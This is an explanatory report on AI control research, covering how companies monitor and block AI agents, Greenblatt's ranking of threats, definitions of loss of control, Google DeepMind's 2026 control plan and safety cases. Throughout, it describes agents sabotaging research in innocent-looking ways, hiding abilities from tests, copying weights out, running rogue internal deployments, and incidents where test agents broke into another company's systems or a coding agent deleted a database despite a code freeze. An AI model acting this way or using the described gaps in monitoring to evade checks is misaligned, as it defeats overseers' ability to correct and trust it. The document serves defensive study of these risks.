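Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. If T rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, √T rises from 100 to 1,000, so the limit on the total loss grows tenfold and the limit on the average loss per decision falls by 90%. But the limit offers no protection if ρ × k is as large as everything at stake, because the system could then destroy it all before the first correction.

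The argument strictly holds only for simpler kinds of machine learning, although Christiano expects something similar for neural networks. It also assumes that people can score the system's decisions correctly. Christiano set sudden catastrophe aside so that he could concentrate on how hard it is to score them.

"Low-stakes" is a slightly misleading name, since the total harm can still be enormous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days, but where things could go badly wrong in "a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

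In *Low-stakes Control*, Hebbar (2025), also at Redwood, applies the idea to sabotage of safety research. Hebbar asks how many actions a catastrophe takes and how incriminating each one looks when examined. If a catastrophe takes hundreds of actions and each is plainly malicious, random checks will solve the problem. If it takes five and each looks like an honest mistake, Hebbar thinks the situation is probably hopeless. Most of the useful research lies between these extremes, on threats that need a few incriminating actions (high-stakes) or many innocent-looking ones (low-stakes).

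Nobody knows yet whether research sabotage would take a few grave actions or many small ones. An agent might have to give slightly worse ideas 10,000 times, or it might only need to put a few errors in software that many experiments share.

A month later, Hebbar instead used the word "diffuse" in the title of another essay, *How can we solve diffuse threats like research sabotage with AI control?* MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, now lists high-stakes control and diffuse control as separate subjects in its catalogue entry for Redwood (MATS's *Redwood Research*).

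### Checking one action in a hundred

Suppose a company's staff check 1% of an agent's actions, chosen at random, and always recognise a harmful action when they look at it. They will catch a single harmful action only 1% of the time. If there are 300 harmful actions, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Now suppose they recognise harm only one time in ten. Each harmful action then has a 0.1% chance of giving the agent away, and the result falls to

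1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

| Number of harmful actions | Chance of catching at least one if staff always recognise harm | If they recognise it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Random checks are unlikely to catch a single harmful action, however good the staff are. If staff check 1% of actions, they have a 1% chance of seeing the harmful one, and doubling the number of checks raises that only to 2%. Choosing the right actions to check helps much more, and Greenblatt considers this particularly important for breaches of security rules. A cheap automated monitor could review every action and pass the most suspicious 1% to staff. If that 1% included the harmful action half the time, the chance of staff seeing it would rise from 1% to 50% with the same number of human checks.

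Against 300 actions, the company makes enough checks, and the main weakness is the staff's judgement. The company could make up for poor judgement by checking 10% of actions instead of 1%, which would cost ten times as much. This works only if the misses are independent. If the staff lack the knowledge to spot one kind of sabotage, they will miss it however many actions they check.

The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, but measured results are only slightly more reassuring. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert sabotage some AI safety experiments and asked AI-assisted auditors to find out which ones and how. The auditors did not distinguish sabotaged from honest research significantly better than chance, and they fully identified the sabotage in only 17% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1,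 working without a human, fully identified it in 32%. In the example above, the auditors' rate would raise the 26% to about 40%, and Claude's would raise it to about 62%. The comparison is loose because each auditor examined a whole research project rather than a single action.

Recognising a fault also doesn't show that the agent intended it. Suppose an honest agent spoils 5% of its experiments by mistake and a saboteur spoils 8%. Reviewers who check 100 experiments would expect five spoiled ones from the honest agent and eight from the saboteur, but an honest agent would spoil eight or more about one time in eight by chance. If they check 2,000, they would expect 100 and 160, and chance no longer explains the difference. They still have to know that 5% is normal for an honest agent. Hebbar suggests estimating that rate from the work of people and of weaker, trusted models, but expects the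 estimate to be poor because every model works differently.

### Blocking an action or judging the work

Carlsmith lists scarcity and slowness among the difficulties of oversight, and both can allow a concentrated failure. Even a company that checks every action will fail to prevent harm that takes a minute if the check takes an hour. For the gravest actions, the company needs a way to hold back anything suspicious until a reviewer has looked at it. Greenblatt points out that the review then has to be quick, because important projects may be waiting.

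Redwood Research's *Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors* (2026) notes that every action has to wait for the monitor, and that monitoring actions one at a time uses more computing power than reviewing long stretches of work together. Having people approve more than a tiny fraction of actions becomes prohibitively expensive as agents do more of the work. Redwood therefore suggests blocking selectively, above all for agents whose permissions would let them do fast, lasting damage. Where an agent doesn't need such a permission, removing it takes fewer resources than selective blocking.

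Blocking does little against diffuse sabotage, because holding back a poor research idea for ten minutes achieves nothing if the reviewer can't tell that it's poor. Since no single idea does much harm, the agent can keep working while people spend days on the review, and the company can spend its money on better review. It could have a second team repeat an experiment from scratch and then examine the cases where the results differ.

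The company can also train the model on the reviewers' assessments. It doesn't have to prove first that the model is misaligned, and a diffuse threat provides many bad examples to train on. But the model learns to satisfy whatever standard the reviewers apply. Hebbar warns that if the standard is poor, training could make an honest model's research worse.

A single discovery is also stronger evidence of bad intent when the action is grave. There is hardly any innocent explanation for an agent trying to copy its weights out of the company, and the company can stop using the model at once. An error the agent leaves in an experiment could be an honest mistake, since human researchers make such errors every week.

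The two kinds of threat also require different evaluation methods. In high-stakes control, the harmful act is usually separate from the task, so evaluators can measure usefulness and safety separately. An agent can do excellent work and still install a malicious program. With diffuse sabotage, the bad work is itself the harm. To find out whether training would correct it, evaluators have to train a model that starts out behaving badly, which takes far more data than testing a fixed model. Hebbar says researchers are much more confused about how to do this properly than about high-stakes evaluations.

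### Grave but not urgent

Greenblatt's essay groups harm that takes few actions with harm that happens quickly, and recommends blocking for both. A reader objected in a comment on Redwood Research's site that a few actions can also cause harm slowly. For example, an agent might produce a batch of training data that would make the next generation of models misaligned. That would be a grave failure from very few actions, but the company would have until the next training run to catch it. The reader's other example is dangerously insecure code that rarely runs.

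The objection is a good one, and Redwood Research has since made much the same distinction. It says some threats have a grace period between the harmful act and the first damage. A flaw in new software does no damage until somebody exploits it, so a check that catches it before then is as good as one that blocks it. Other threats do damage immediately, but the damage stays limited. A stolen access key may cost the company money every hour, but the loss stops when somebody disables the key. Redwood reserves the term "live failure" for damage that is both rapid and hard to recover from, such as the theft of a model's weights. It isn't sure how much of the total risk comes from live failures, so it doesn't know how much effort should go into blocking.

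The key question is therefore whether the company's review will finish before the harm begins. Google DeepMind's 2026 plan uses a similar rule to choose between an immediate and a delayed response. If a review takes a week and nobody will use the training data for a month, the agent can keep working during the review.

Greenblatt partly allowed for this. He mentions critical work that an agent could sabotage in a few actions, and thinks companies can easily identify these rare cases and review them more closely. But extra time alone doesn't improve reviewers' judgement. A batch of training data that looks innocent is close to the case Hebbar calls hopeless, where there are only a few actions and each looks like honest work. The month before training is valuable mainly because it allows a kind of review far too slow and expensive for everyday use.

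### Greenblatt's order of priorities

Greenblatt ranks the threats by how much work control researchers should put into them. The order reflects how bad each failure would be, how hard it would be to prevent, and whether his wider plan depends on preventing it.

| Priority | What control should achieve | Main reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent or catch rogue internal deployments | They could give an AI great computing power and influence over everything the company does |
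| 2 | Get useful, unsabotaged work from AIs, starting with safety research that is easy to check | Making later systems safe depends on this work |
| 3 | Prevent other security failures, including a model copying itself out of the company | An escaped copy would probably have less computing power and no inside access |
| 4 | Prevent substantial manipulation of people | It could slip past basic checks, but seems less urgent |
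| 5 | Stop models from hiding their abilities in tests or manipulating experiments on them | He gives no separate argument |
| 6 | Get useful work on tasks that are hard to check, such as strategic advice | It would help a lot, but his plan can do without it |
| 7 | Prevent flagrant harm outside the company, such as terrorism or hacking | Reasonable monitoring should catch it fairly easily |

Greenblatt ranks rogue internal deployments above an escaped AI because the company's data centre has the computing power. An AI that secretly used a quarter of that power and could tamper with any program there would effectively control the company's main operations. It could sabotage all the safety research and interfere with the safeguards. An escaped copy would have to find computers elsewhere and might fall behind other developers' models.

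However, Redwood Research notes that an internal deployment is easier to end once somebody finds it, because the company knows where its data centre is and can shut it down. Greenblatt also says it is quite unclear whether such a large deployment could go unnoticed. He thinks this is most plausible once AIs do most of the research and people have lost track of what all the computers are doing.

Greenblatt ranks safety research second because of how he hopes the dangerous period will end. Developers would use controlled AIs to build a system that is trustworthy and just capable enough to take over the safety work from people. Sabotage could ruin this plan by making the new system seem aligned when it isn't. The plan doesn't require a brilliant new theory, so he can rank work that is hard to check much lower.

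The last-place ranking looks more doubtful after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests. Greenblatt's optimism depended on companies monitoring their agents at all, and OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitors on those tests. The attack fell far short of the large-scale harm he has in mind, but it suggests that companies can neglect even easy precautions like monitoring.

### When the developer has less time, or more

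The ranking assumes a developer that takes the danger seriously but is in a hurry, and that would be willing and able to pause for about six months to reduce the risk from misalignment. If the developer were less willing to pause, Greenblatt would rank useful safety work above stopping rogue internal deployments, because stopping them might no longer be feasible.

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025), Redwood's chief executive, imagines such a company, where only ten employees really worry about misalignment. They might have 3% of the company's computing power, and colleagues would drop any safeguard that made their own work harder. Some commenters thought 3% was far too generous. One doubted that any useful safeguard would leave everyone else's work undisturbed, but could imagine the ten employees monitoring AI agents after the fact. It would be harder for them to impose blocking,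 because colleagues would have to wait for it, so a careless company may well lose its protection against concentrated failures first.

If there were much more willingness to pause, for example if a pause of over five years were likely, Greenblatt might instead put preventing escape ahead of getting useful work. An escaped AI could keep developing while everyone else had stopped, which could make a long pause impossible to sustain. There is less to lose from an escape if the developer was never going to pause for long. A long pause also makes the AI's help less urgent, because people have years to do the research themselves.

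A later essay, Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), roughly estimates how much time different levels of political support would allow for safety work. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years, and action by the US government one to three. A leading company acting alone might have a lead of two to nine months to use for this work. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next training run by at least six weeks, about a quarter of the pause that Greenblatt's ranking assumes. A company might wait longer after a serious warning, but on that evidence the ranking for less willing developers deserves at least as much attention as the one in the table.

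## How much control is lost, and by whom: two accounts of loss of control

An AI that escapes from its developer is much less dangerous if somebody can still shut it down a week later. The main definitions of loss of control differ on whether they include such a case.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes any risk from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code's wording covers far more because it includes temporary losses, such as people losing that ability for an afternoon and then regaining it.

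The 2025 edition of the Safety Report defined loss of control as requiring "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a slow and extremely expensive recovery would count. The current definition includes such cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older phrase and also includes cases in which people cede control passively. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer wording because that wording limits emergency planning to catastrophes, and builds its framework on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control by whether a human operator can still prevent or constrain undesired outcomes, regardless of whether the loss is permanent.

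The choice matters more now that legislators use the term. California's SB 53 makes loss of control one of the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models have to report. The law counts a loss of control when it causes death or bodily injury, whether or not anyone can regain control. A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader. Read literally, it covers any AI system that deviates from its operators' rules, so the Replit incident would count as a loss of control as soon as the agent broke the code freeze.

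### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, worry that a vague definition of loss of control will cause false alarms and lead people to miss real warnings. They propose three degrees of lost control instead of a single threshold.

They started with 130 publications on the risks of future AI. They kept passages that explained in detail how a disaster would happen and fitted at least one of four existing definitions, which left 40 scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate what the outcome would cost.

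They then placed the 12 on a graph with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a scenario affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it would be to stop the harm, which means stopping both the AI and whatever process it has set off. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, without standing the fallen ones back up.

Both axes use economic cost as a proxy, on the reasoning that worse disasters and longer ones generally cost more. The units are arbitrary:

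score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The scale runs from 0 points for a cost of $1 to 100 points for $550 trillion, slightly more than the estimated cost of human extinction. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The lowest degree ends at $1.4 billion, or 62 points. Stix and colleagues got this figure by adjusting a $1 billion threshold for inflation. A 2011 US government risk assessment had used that threshold to classify a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

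| Degree | Meaning | Example | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain | Replit's agent deletes a database | Below $1.4 billion | Below 62 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm, difficult but possible to contain | An AI robs financial systems to bribe and harass people | $3 billion | 64 |
| Bounded loss of control | As above | A security AI locks administrators out of critical US systems | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
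| Bounded loss of control | As above | An AI releases a virus that kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm | Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. None is a deviation, so Stix and colleagues infer that researchers don't mean such small events when they speak of losing control. That inference is a little weak, because people who write scenarios about future AI tend to choose dramatic ones. Judged by cost, the test agents that entered real companies' systems in 2026 were also deviations, although OpenAI's were not easy to contain. Stix and colleagues allow that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

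### What the scores can't show

Stix and colleagues found persistence too hard to price separately, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes of the graph, which puts every scenario on a diagonal line. This hides differences in persistence, the point on which the definitions disagree. In one scenario, an email assistant gradually makes people anxious and distrustful, and it takes years for everyone to notice. Stix and colleagues price this at $6.3 billion a year by assuming that one more American adult in a hundred develops an anxiety disorder. That gives it about 66 points, close to the bank robbery's 64, though a robbery might be over in days.

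The logarithm also puts the worst outcomes close together. A virus that kills about 30% of humanity is only four or five points from extinction, a smaller gap than the one between a loss of $1 billion and a loss of $10 billion. Extinction has a price only because Stix and colleagues average the world's total wealth with an older estimate that values each life at $50,000. They concede that such scenarios may be over-represented because they are easy to price.

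Some of the figures are very rough. To estimate the economic damage from the security AI, Stix and colleagues imagined Hurricane Sandy, and then the far more destructive Hurricane Maria, hitting the whole United States. This gave estimates of $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion. The second is about twenty times the first, but they are only nine points apart on the graph.

Stix and colleagues describe the boundaries as inexact and invite others to find a better method. The three degrees are still useful as vocabulary, though the numbers add little to the verbal descriptions. An official who reads "bounded loss of control" can tell that people could end the crisis but that doing so would require sacrifices. Neither the Code's definition nor the Safety Report's makes this clear.

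### Three levers outside the model

Researchers disagree about which abilities would let an AI cause a loss of control and how strong those abilities would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore focus on three things that people can decide without resolving that disagreement.

The deployment context is what the system does and where it does it. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is in a different context from one that helps the same army choose targets. Affordances are the resources the system can reach, such as the internet or a user's files, and permissions are what it may do with them. For example, access to a social media site is an affordance, and being allowed to post there is a permission.

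Stix and colleagues work through the example of an assistant that summarises and answers a person's email, beginning with the context in which it is used. If the inbox mostly receives newsletters and invitations, the stakes are low, because the worst likely result is a missed event or a lost subscription. At a women's shelter, the stakes would be high, because one leaked address could get somebody killed. Some contexts are too dangerous for an AI system to be deployed in, whatever the safeguards, and Stix and colleagues give direct control of nuclear weapons as an example.

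They then ask whether the task requires each affordance and permission (the rule of least privilege) and whether a narrower version would be enough.

| Proposed access | Type | What could go wrong | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet | Affordance | Many things, and answering email doesn't require it | None |
| The user's files | Affordance | It attaches a confidential document | One folder that only the user can fill |
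| The calendar | Affordance | It reveals a private appointment | Free and busy times only |
| Reading email | Permission | It passes on what other people wrote | The current conversation only |
| Sending email | Permission | It sends something the user would have stopped | The user approves each message |
| Downloading attachments | Permission | It installs malicious software | A few safer file types, or none |
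| Deleting email | Permission | The user can't get a message back | Archiving |

The example leaves out attackers who hide instructions in the emails they send. For an assistant that reads strangers' messages, this is probably the most obvious danger. The narrower access would help here too, since a hijacked assistant can't do much if it has no internet connection, can access only one folder and needs approval to send anything.

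A system with so little access also can't help very much. If it sees only the current conversation, it can't find an address that somebody sent last month. The user could let it ask for more access when needed, but may stop reading the requests if they come often. Stix and colleagues add that a more capable system might persuade its user to agree.

They don't expect these restrictions to last, because companies and armed forces will want to give better systems wider access. They predict that society will reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger. They trace several possible futures from that point and conclude that most end in loss of control.

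But counting futures doesn't show how likely each one is. A steady risk of 1% a year adds up to about 50% over 69 years, while a risk that starts at 1% and halves every year never adds up to more than 2%. The outcome depends on whether safeguards improve faster than access widens, which the argument leaves open.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

Stix and colleagues ask what an AI might do if people lost control of it, whereas Chin and colleagues start from what people want to do. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals are attainable and their achievement isn't a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway. A lottery winner isn't in control either, because nobody can win reliably without cheating.

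If a delivery driver steals a truckload of parcels, the driver is in control instead of the company. The company can also lose control at one level but keep it at another, since it may lose a truck and still deliver the parcels with a replacement truck.

Chin and colleagues identify four requirements for being in control, and the payments company Klarna shows how they apply to an institution that relies on AI. In 2024 Klarna reported that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and that customer satisfaction had improved. It reduced its staff and credited its chatbots. Later it admitted it had gone too far and began hiring people again. Chin and colleagues discuss Klarna only under their third requirement, but the other three also apply to it.

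The first is the ability to set goals and change them when they fail. Klarna evidently kept this ability, since it reversed its policy. AI can make a reversal harder, because a company that has paid a great deal for a system built around one goal may be reluctant to accept that the goal was wrong.

An institution also needs a working loop in which it senses what is happening, decides how to respond, acts, and then looks again. A customer service department learns what is happening mainly from complaints and satisfaction scores. If a chatbot marks a case as resolved whenever the customer stops replying, people who give up in frustration will be counted as successes, and the managers will make sensible decisions based on false information.

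*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies a similar loop to AI developers and distinguishes the ways it can fail. A manager may give a bad order despite having accurate information, or because the information was late or wrong. A good order may never reach the people or machines it concerns, or may reach them without having the expected effect. These failures need different fixes. Better monitoring, for example, would help a manager who has false information but not one who ignores accurate reports.

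The third requirement is enough variety of response, which the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heating system that copes with mild weather but not a blizzard lacks it. Chin and colleagues suggest that Klarna seemed to gain variety when it adopted chatbots and then lost some when its staff left. Suppose 3,000 customers write in each day, and the chatbot answers the 2,000 easy questions while people answer the 1,000 hard ones. If the company cuts its staff until they can answer only 800, it falls behind by 200 cases a day, or 6,000 a month, even though the chatbot still answers two-thirds of all customers well.

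Variety can shrink even if nobody leaves. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which researchers gave people an AI assistant for tasks such as fraction problems, then took it away without warning. Those people solved 57% of the fraction problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had an assistant, and they gave up on more problems. This shows that people came to depend on the assistant for one kind of task, but not that they permanently lost a skill.

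Finally, the goals of an institution's parts have to support the goals of the whole. A chatbot that tries to close chats quickly may work against a company that wants its customers' problems solved. Chin and colleagues interpret Air Canada's chatbot as trying to be helpful when it promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy didn't allow.

Alignment and variety often conflict. A chatbot that can issue refunds will solve more cases and give away more money by mistake. If the company withdraws the permission, the mistakes stop, but somebody else has to handle the refunds. Every restriction in the email example also reduces the variety of the person who relies on the assistant. This explains why users keep loosening the restrictions, even though the restrictions may be justified.

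### Losing control without losing control of any AI

Klarna lost some of its ability to look after its customers, and this didn't require its chatbot to disobey. The company could presumably have switched the chatbot off at any time, but doing so would not have brought back the people who had left.

An institution can lose control because of AI it doesn't use. AI has made fake evidence easy to generate, but checking it still takes a lot of work, so a court that uses no AI may fall behind on genuine cases. The court could not fix this by withdrawing an AI system's permissions.

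People can also lose control of an AI system without losing control of everything else. Jer Crane lost control of a coding agent for nine seconds, but PocketOS eventually got its data back and stayed in business. Chin and colleagues think that people may be able to keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems, much as a shepherd can move a flock without commanding each sheep. The comparison works as long as the AI systems are weaker than the people guiding them. If people lost control of the kind of system that worries Redwood, they could soon lose everything else, so control of the AI would still be necessary even if it wasn't sufficient.

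*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a whole civilisation. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, AI could spread step by step through the economy, culture and the state until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Incentives drive the process, and no AI has to rebel. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep its workers healthy and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from companies that employed almost nobody, that reason would weaken, even if every AI in the country did exactly what its owner asked.

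The three degrees don't cover this outcome. Stix and colleagues exclude disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. Two of their four extinction scenarios come from works about humanity's permanent disempowerment, and they could put a dollar cost on these only because the works describe extinction as a likely form of disempowerment or a likely route to it. A world in which everyone survives but nobody's vote matters has no obvious dollar cost, and it might even be richer than the present one.

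Gradual loss of control is also hard to date. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that people will lose control gradually as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. Stix and colleagues warn that people may not be able to say when they lost control. An emergency plan triggered by a particular event may therefore never start.

### Does so broad a definition still guide action?

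The definition Chin and colleagues propose is too broad for laws and emergency plans, where a narrower one like the Safety Report's is clearly better. Their examples of lost control include a broken thermostat, a skidding truck and the *Titanic*, and they say that such losses have existed for a long time and often do no harm. If SB 53 used their definition, a developer might have to file a report whenever it missed a target.

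The definition is more useful within a single institution, because it leads to precautions that a review of the AI's permissions would miss. A chatbot with minimal permissions can still replace the staff who handle the hard cases. Before cutting those jobs, a company could switch the chatbot off for a day and see which of the company's goals were still met. It could also arrange a second supplier. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through APIs, so a failure at one of them could affect many firms at once.

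Humanity as a whole is a harder case because it has no single set of goals and, even before AI, didn't reliably achieve the ones most people share. Some critics argue that people can't lose control they never had. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's, but it isn't obvious who would do this. A company that keeps spare staff, for example, has to pay wages that its competitors don't.

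The question is easier to answer for a particular group and goal. A government can find out whether a city's hospitals could treat emergency patients for a week without AI, and require them to keep enough trained staff if they couldn't. Voters can ask whether they are still able to remove a government that uses AI to watch them. Each test could reveal a loss of control while there was still time to reverse it, though neither measures disempowerment in general.

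## How control research divides its work: Google DeepMind's 2026 plan

On 18 June 2026 Google DeepMind published the AI Control Roadmap, a plan for detecting signs that Google is losing control of the AI agents it uses internally while it can still act. Shah and Flynn (2026) call alignment the primary defence in their announcement of the plan, *Securing the future of AI agents*. Control adds a layer of security that treats every agent as potentially misaligned, like a rogue employee with access to the office.

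Shah and Flynn also compare control to a driving instructor with a second set of pedals, who trusts the student but can brake if necessary. Google gradually gives an agent more permissions as the agent behaves well. The comparison fits an agent that makes mistakes better than one that schemes, because a learner driver isn't waiting for a chance to misbehave unobserved. SaaStr's advice to start agents on minimal permissions had the same weakness. The rest of the plan matters more against a scheming agent because it doesn't depend on the agent earning trust.

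### Threats, responses and measurements

Google DeepMind divides the work into three parts: deciding what an agent might do, detecting and stopping it, and measuring how well that works.

To classify the threats, Google DeepMind adapted ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, lists three categories. "Loss of control" includes a hidden, unmonitored deployment inside the company, "work sabotage" includes quietly spoiling safety research, and "direct harm" includes stealing a model's weights or destroying critical assets. These resemble Greenblatt's three clusters, although he counts the theft of weights as a breach of security rules. "Loss of control" has a much narrower meaning here than in the Safety Report or the EU's Code, because it concerns events inside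 one company.

The catalogue breaks each attack into smaller steps. This helps the defender, who may need to notice only one of them. If an attack takes four steps and the defender has a 50% chance of noticing each, it will miss all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The chance of missing all four would be higher if whatever hides one step also hides the next.

Kahn counts about 15 proposed safeguards, some of which limit what an agent can access. Companies usually give employees permissions according to their role, but Flynn points out that one agent may do the work of several roles in an afternoon. Flynn therefore wants permissions to change with the task, which would apply least privilege to each task instead of each agent. An agent could read customers' records while it investigates a billing error, then lose that access when it starts on an advertisement.

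Other safeguards rely on AI supervisors that review an agent's reasoning, plans and actions, and can block an action before it does damage. In Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*, the computer scientist Dawn Song warns that this oversight fails if the supervising model protects its peer. Google DeepMind says it uses trusted systems as supervisors. In control research, CSET explains, these are usually older, less capable models that researchers understand better. Such models are less likely to be working against their developers, but they also miss more, especially as the agents improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the unverified alignment of AI overseers a core research gap.

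### Coverage, recall and time to response

Google DeepMind measures the system's performance in three ways. Coverage is the share of agents' activity that the system monitors, recall is the share of misaligned behaviour that it catches, and time to response is how long the company takes to act.

Suppose agents misbehave 1,000 times in a year. With 90% coverage, the monitors see 900 of these cases, and with 80% recall on what they see, they catch 720:

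0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or 72%

This assumes that agents misbehave no more often in the unmonitored tenth of their work than elsewhere. If half of the 1,000 cases happened there, the monitors would cover only 500 and catch 400, even though neither percentage had changed. That could easily happen, because companies may be slowest to monitor their newest and most unusual projects. OpenAI, for example, wasn't running its reasoning monitors on the tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

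A late response lowers the figure further. If a quarter of the 720 cases do their damage within an hour and the company takes two hours to react, it prevents the harm in only 540. Manheim and Homewood make a similar point with a rough formula from the Replit and PocketOS cases, which uses the share of harm that people can repair instead of the time they take.

Recall is the hardest of the three to measure, since a company can't count the misbehaviour it missed. It can stage known examples and see how many its monitors catch, and Google DeepMind plans to run drills, but the result applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour someone thought to include. None of the three measures counts false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall but be useless. Shah and Flynn give no figures for any of the three, so outsiders can't judge how well the system works.

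### Two abilities that determine the defences

Google DeepMind plans to strengthen its defences as models become more capable. A model's ability to evade detection determines how closely the company should monitor it, on a scale from D1 to D4. Its ability to carry out an attack determines how quickly the company has to respond, on a scale from R1 to R3. The table simplifies each scale to two levels.

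| | Limited ability to do harm | Great ability to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor at evading detection** | Read the model's written reasoning, and repair any damage afterwards | Read the reasoning, but block dangerous actions before they happen |
| **Good at evading detection** | Examine behaviour and perhaps the model's inner workings; delayed repair is still enough | Do both: closer examination and immediate blocking |

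A single scale of danger would waste money on safeguards that some models don't need. Blocking slows agents down and would achieve little against a secretive model that can only do reversible harm. A dangerous model that writes down exactly what it intends to do doesn't need closer examination. OpenAI's agents were close to this second case in July 2026. They could break into another company's servers but discussed it in plain language, so a faster response was needed more than better detection.

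Axios reports that Google DeepMind thinks truly dangerous autonomous agents don't exist yet. The attack on Hugging Face came less than a month later, which suggests a company could need the higher response levels sooner than it expects.

The plan works only if the company can measure both abilities. The ability to evade detection is especially hard to measure because a model that has it may hide it during the test. Developers can also accidentally make detection harder. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that using a monitor's output as a training signal risks making the monitor less reliable, because the model may learn to pass the monitor's checks without behaving better.

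### A million coding tasks

Google DeepMind has tried out part of the plan. A prototype reviewed the records of a million coding-agent tasks after they had run and passed suspicious cases to people. The company classified each flagged event by the type of threat. Most came from agents that had misunderstood an instruction or pursued the user's goal too eagerly, without hostile intent. The company used what it learned to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. The monitor responds to problems such as unintended deletion of data.

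That monitor would have been useful to Lemkin and Crane. The finding also gives companies a practical reason to pay for control before any model schemes.

This finding is weaker evidence about how often agents scheme. "Most" could mean 51% or 99.9%, and Shah and Flynn don't say how many events the prototype flagged. A capable saboteur would also make its work look like a misunderstanding, so a reviewer might classify it as harmless. And a million tasks is a small sample for behaviour that occurs only when a rare opportunity arises. If an agent tried something hostile once in ten million tasks, a million tasks would have only about a 10% chance of including an attempt.

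### From safeguards to a safety case

CSET divides control work slightly differently, by what it contributes to managing risk. Mitigations reduce the risk, control evaluations measure how well they do so against an agent that misbehaves, and control safety cases are arguments, based on those results, that the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, a company might block agents from deleting live data, find that the block stops 98% of staged attempts, and argue that it can tolerate the other 2% because it keeps separate backups. The evaluation supports only the 98% figure, so the company must separately justify its claim about the backups.

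Google DeepMind's announcement is mostly about mitigations and measurements. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, explain how to build the argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers first describe the whole system, including the people and software around the model, and where they will use it. They specify which outcomes are unacceptable, justify their assumptions about the setting, and divide the system into parts. They then have to show that the parts are unlikely to cause any of those outcomes, either alone or together. The argument might conclude that the risk of a catastrophe is below 0.1%, for example, over a fixed period, after which the developers have to make the case again.

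Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Argument | Claim about the AI system | Why the diamond is safe | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | It couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant | The system has abilities that the tests didn't reveal |
| Control | It couldn't cause one with these safeguards in place | The robber is in jail | There is a way round the safeguards that the testers missed |
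| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | The robber doesn't steal | It behaves differently outside the tests |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges that it is safe | The head of the security firm says so | The adviser is mistaken or dishonest |

They expect developers to rely on arguments further down the table as models improve. Tests for dangerous abilities are practical and can provide strong evidence, but they stop helping once a system has those abilities. A system that could do half of a large economy's mental work would probably have some of them. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that control arguments will fail later, because they assume that the red team can find attacks at least as good as the model's, which is hard to defend when the model is about as capable as a human expert. The remaining two arguments both depend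 on trust, because developers can't defer to an AI adviser until they have shown that it is trustworthy.

Google DeepMind combines the two middle arguments by treating alignment as the main defence and control as insurance. This is sensible as long as alignment and control don't fail for the same reason. A model that had learned to deceive its developers about its aims might also be good at deceiving its monitors.

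### When a test supports a claim about real use

Evaluators can't safely let a model try to support itself on the internet to see whether it can, so they give it a smaller "proxy" task. One example from Clymer and colleagues is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Failure is informative only if the model would need to be able to do something like this to survive online. If it could earn money another way, failing the task is very little evidence that it couldn't support itself.

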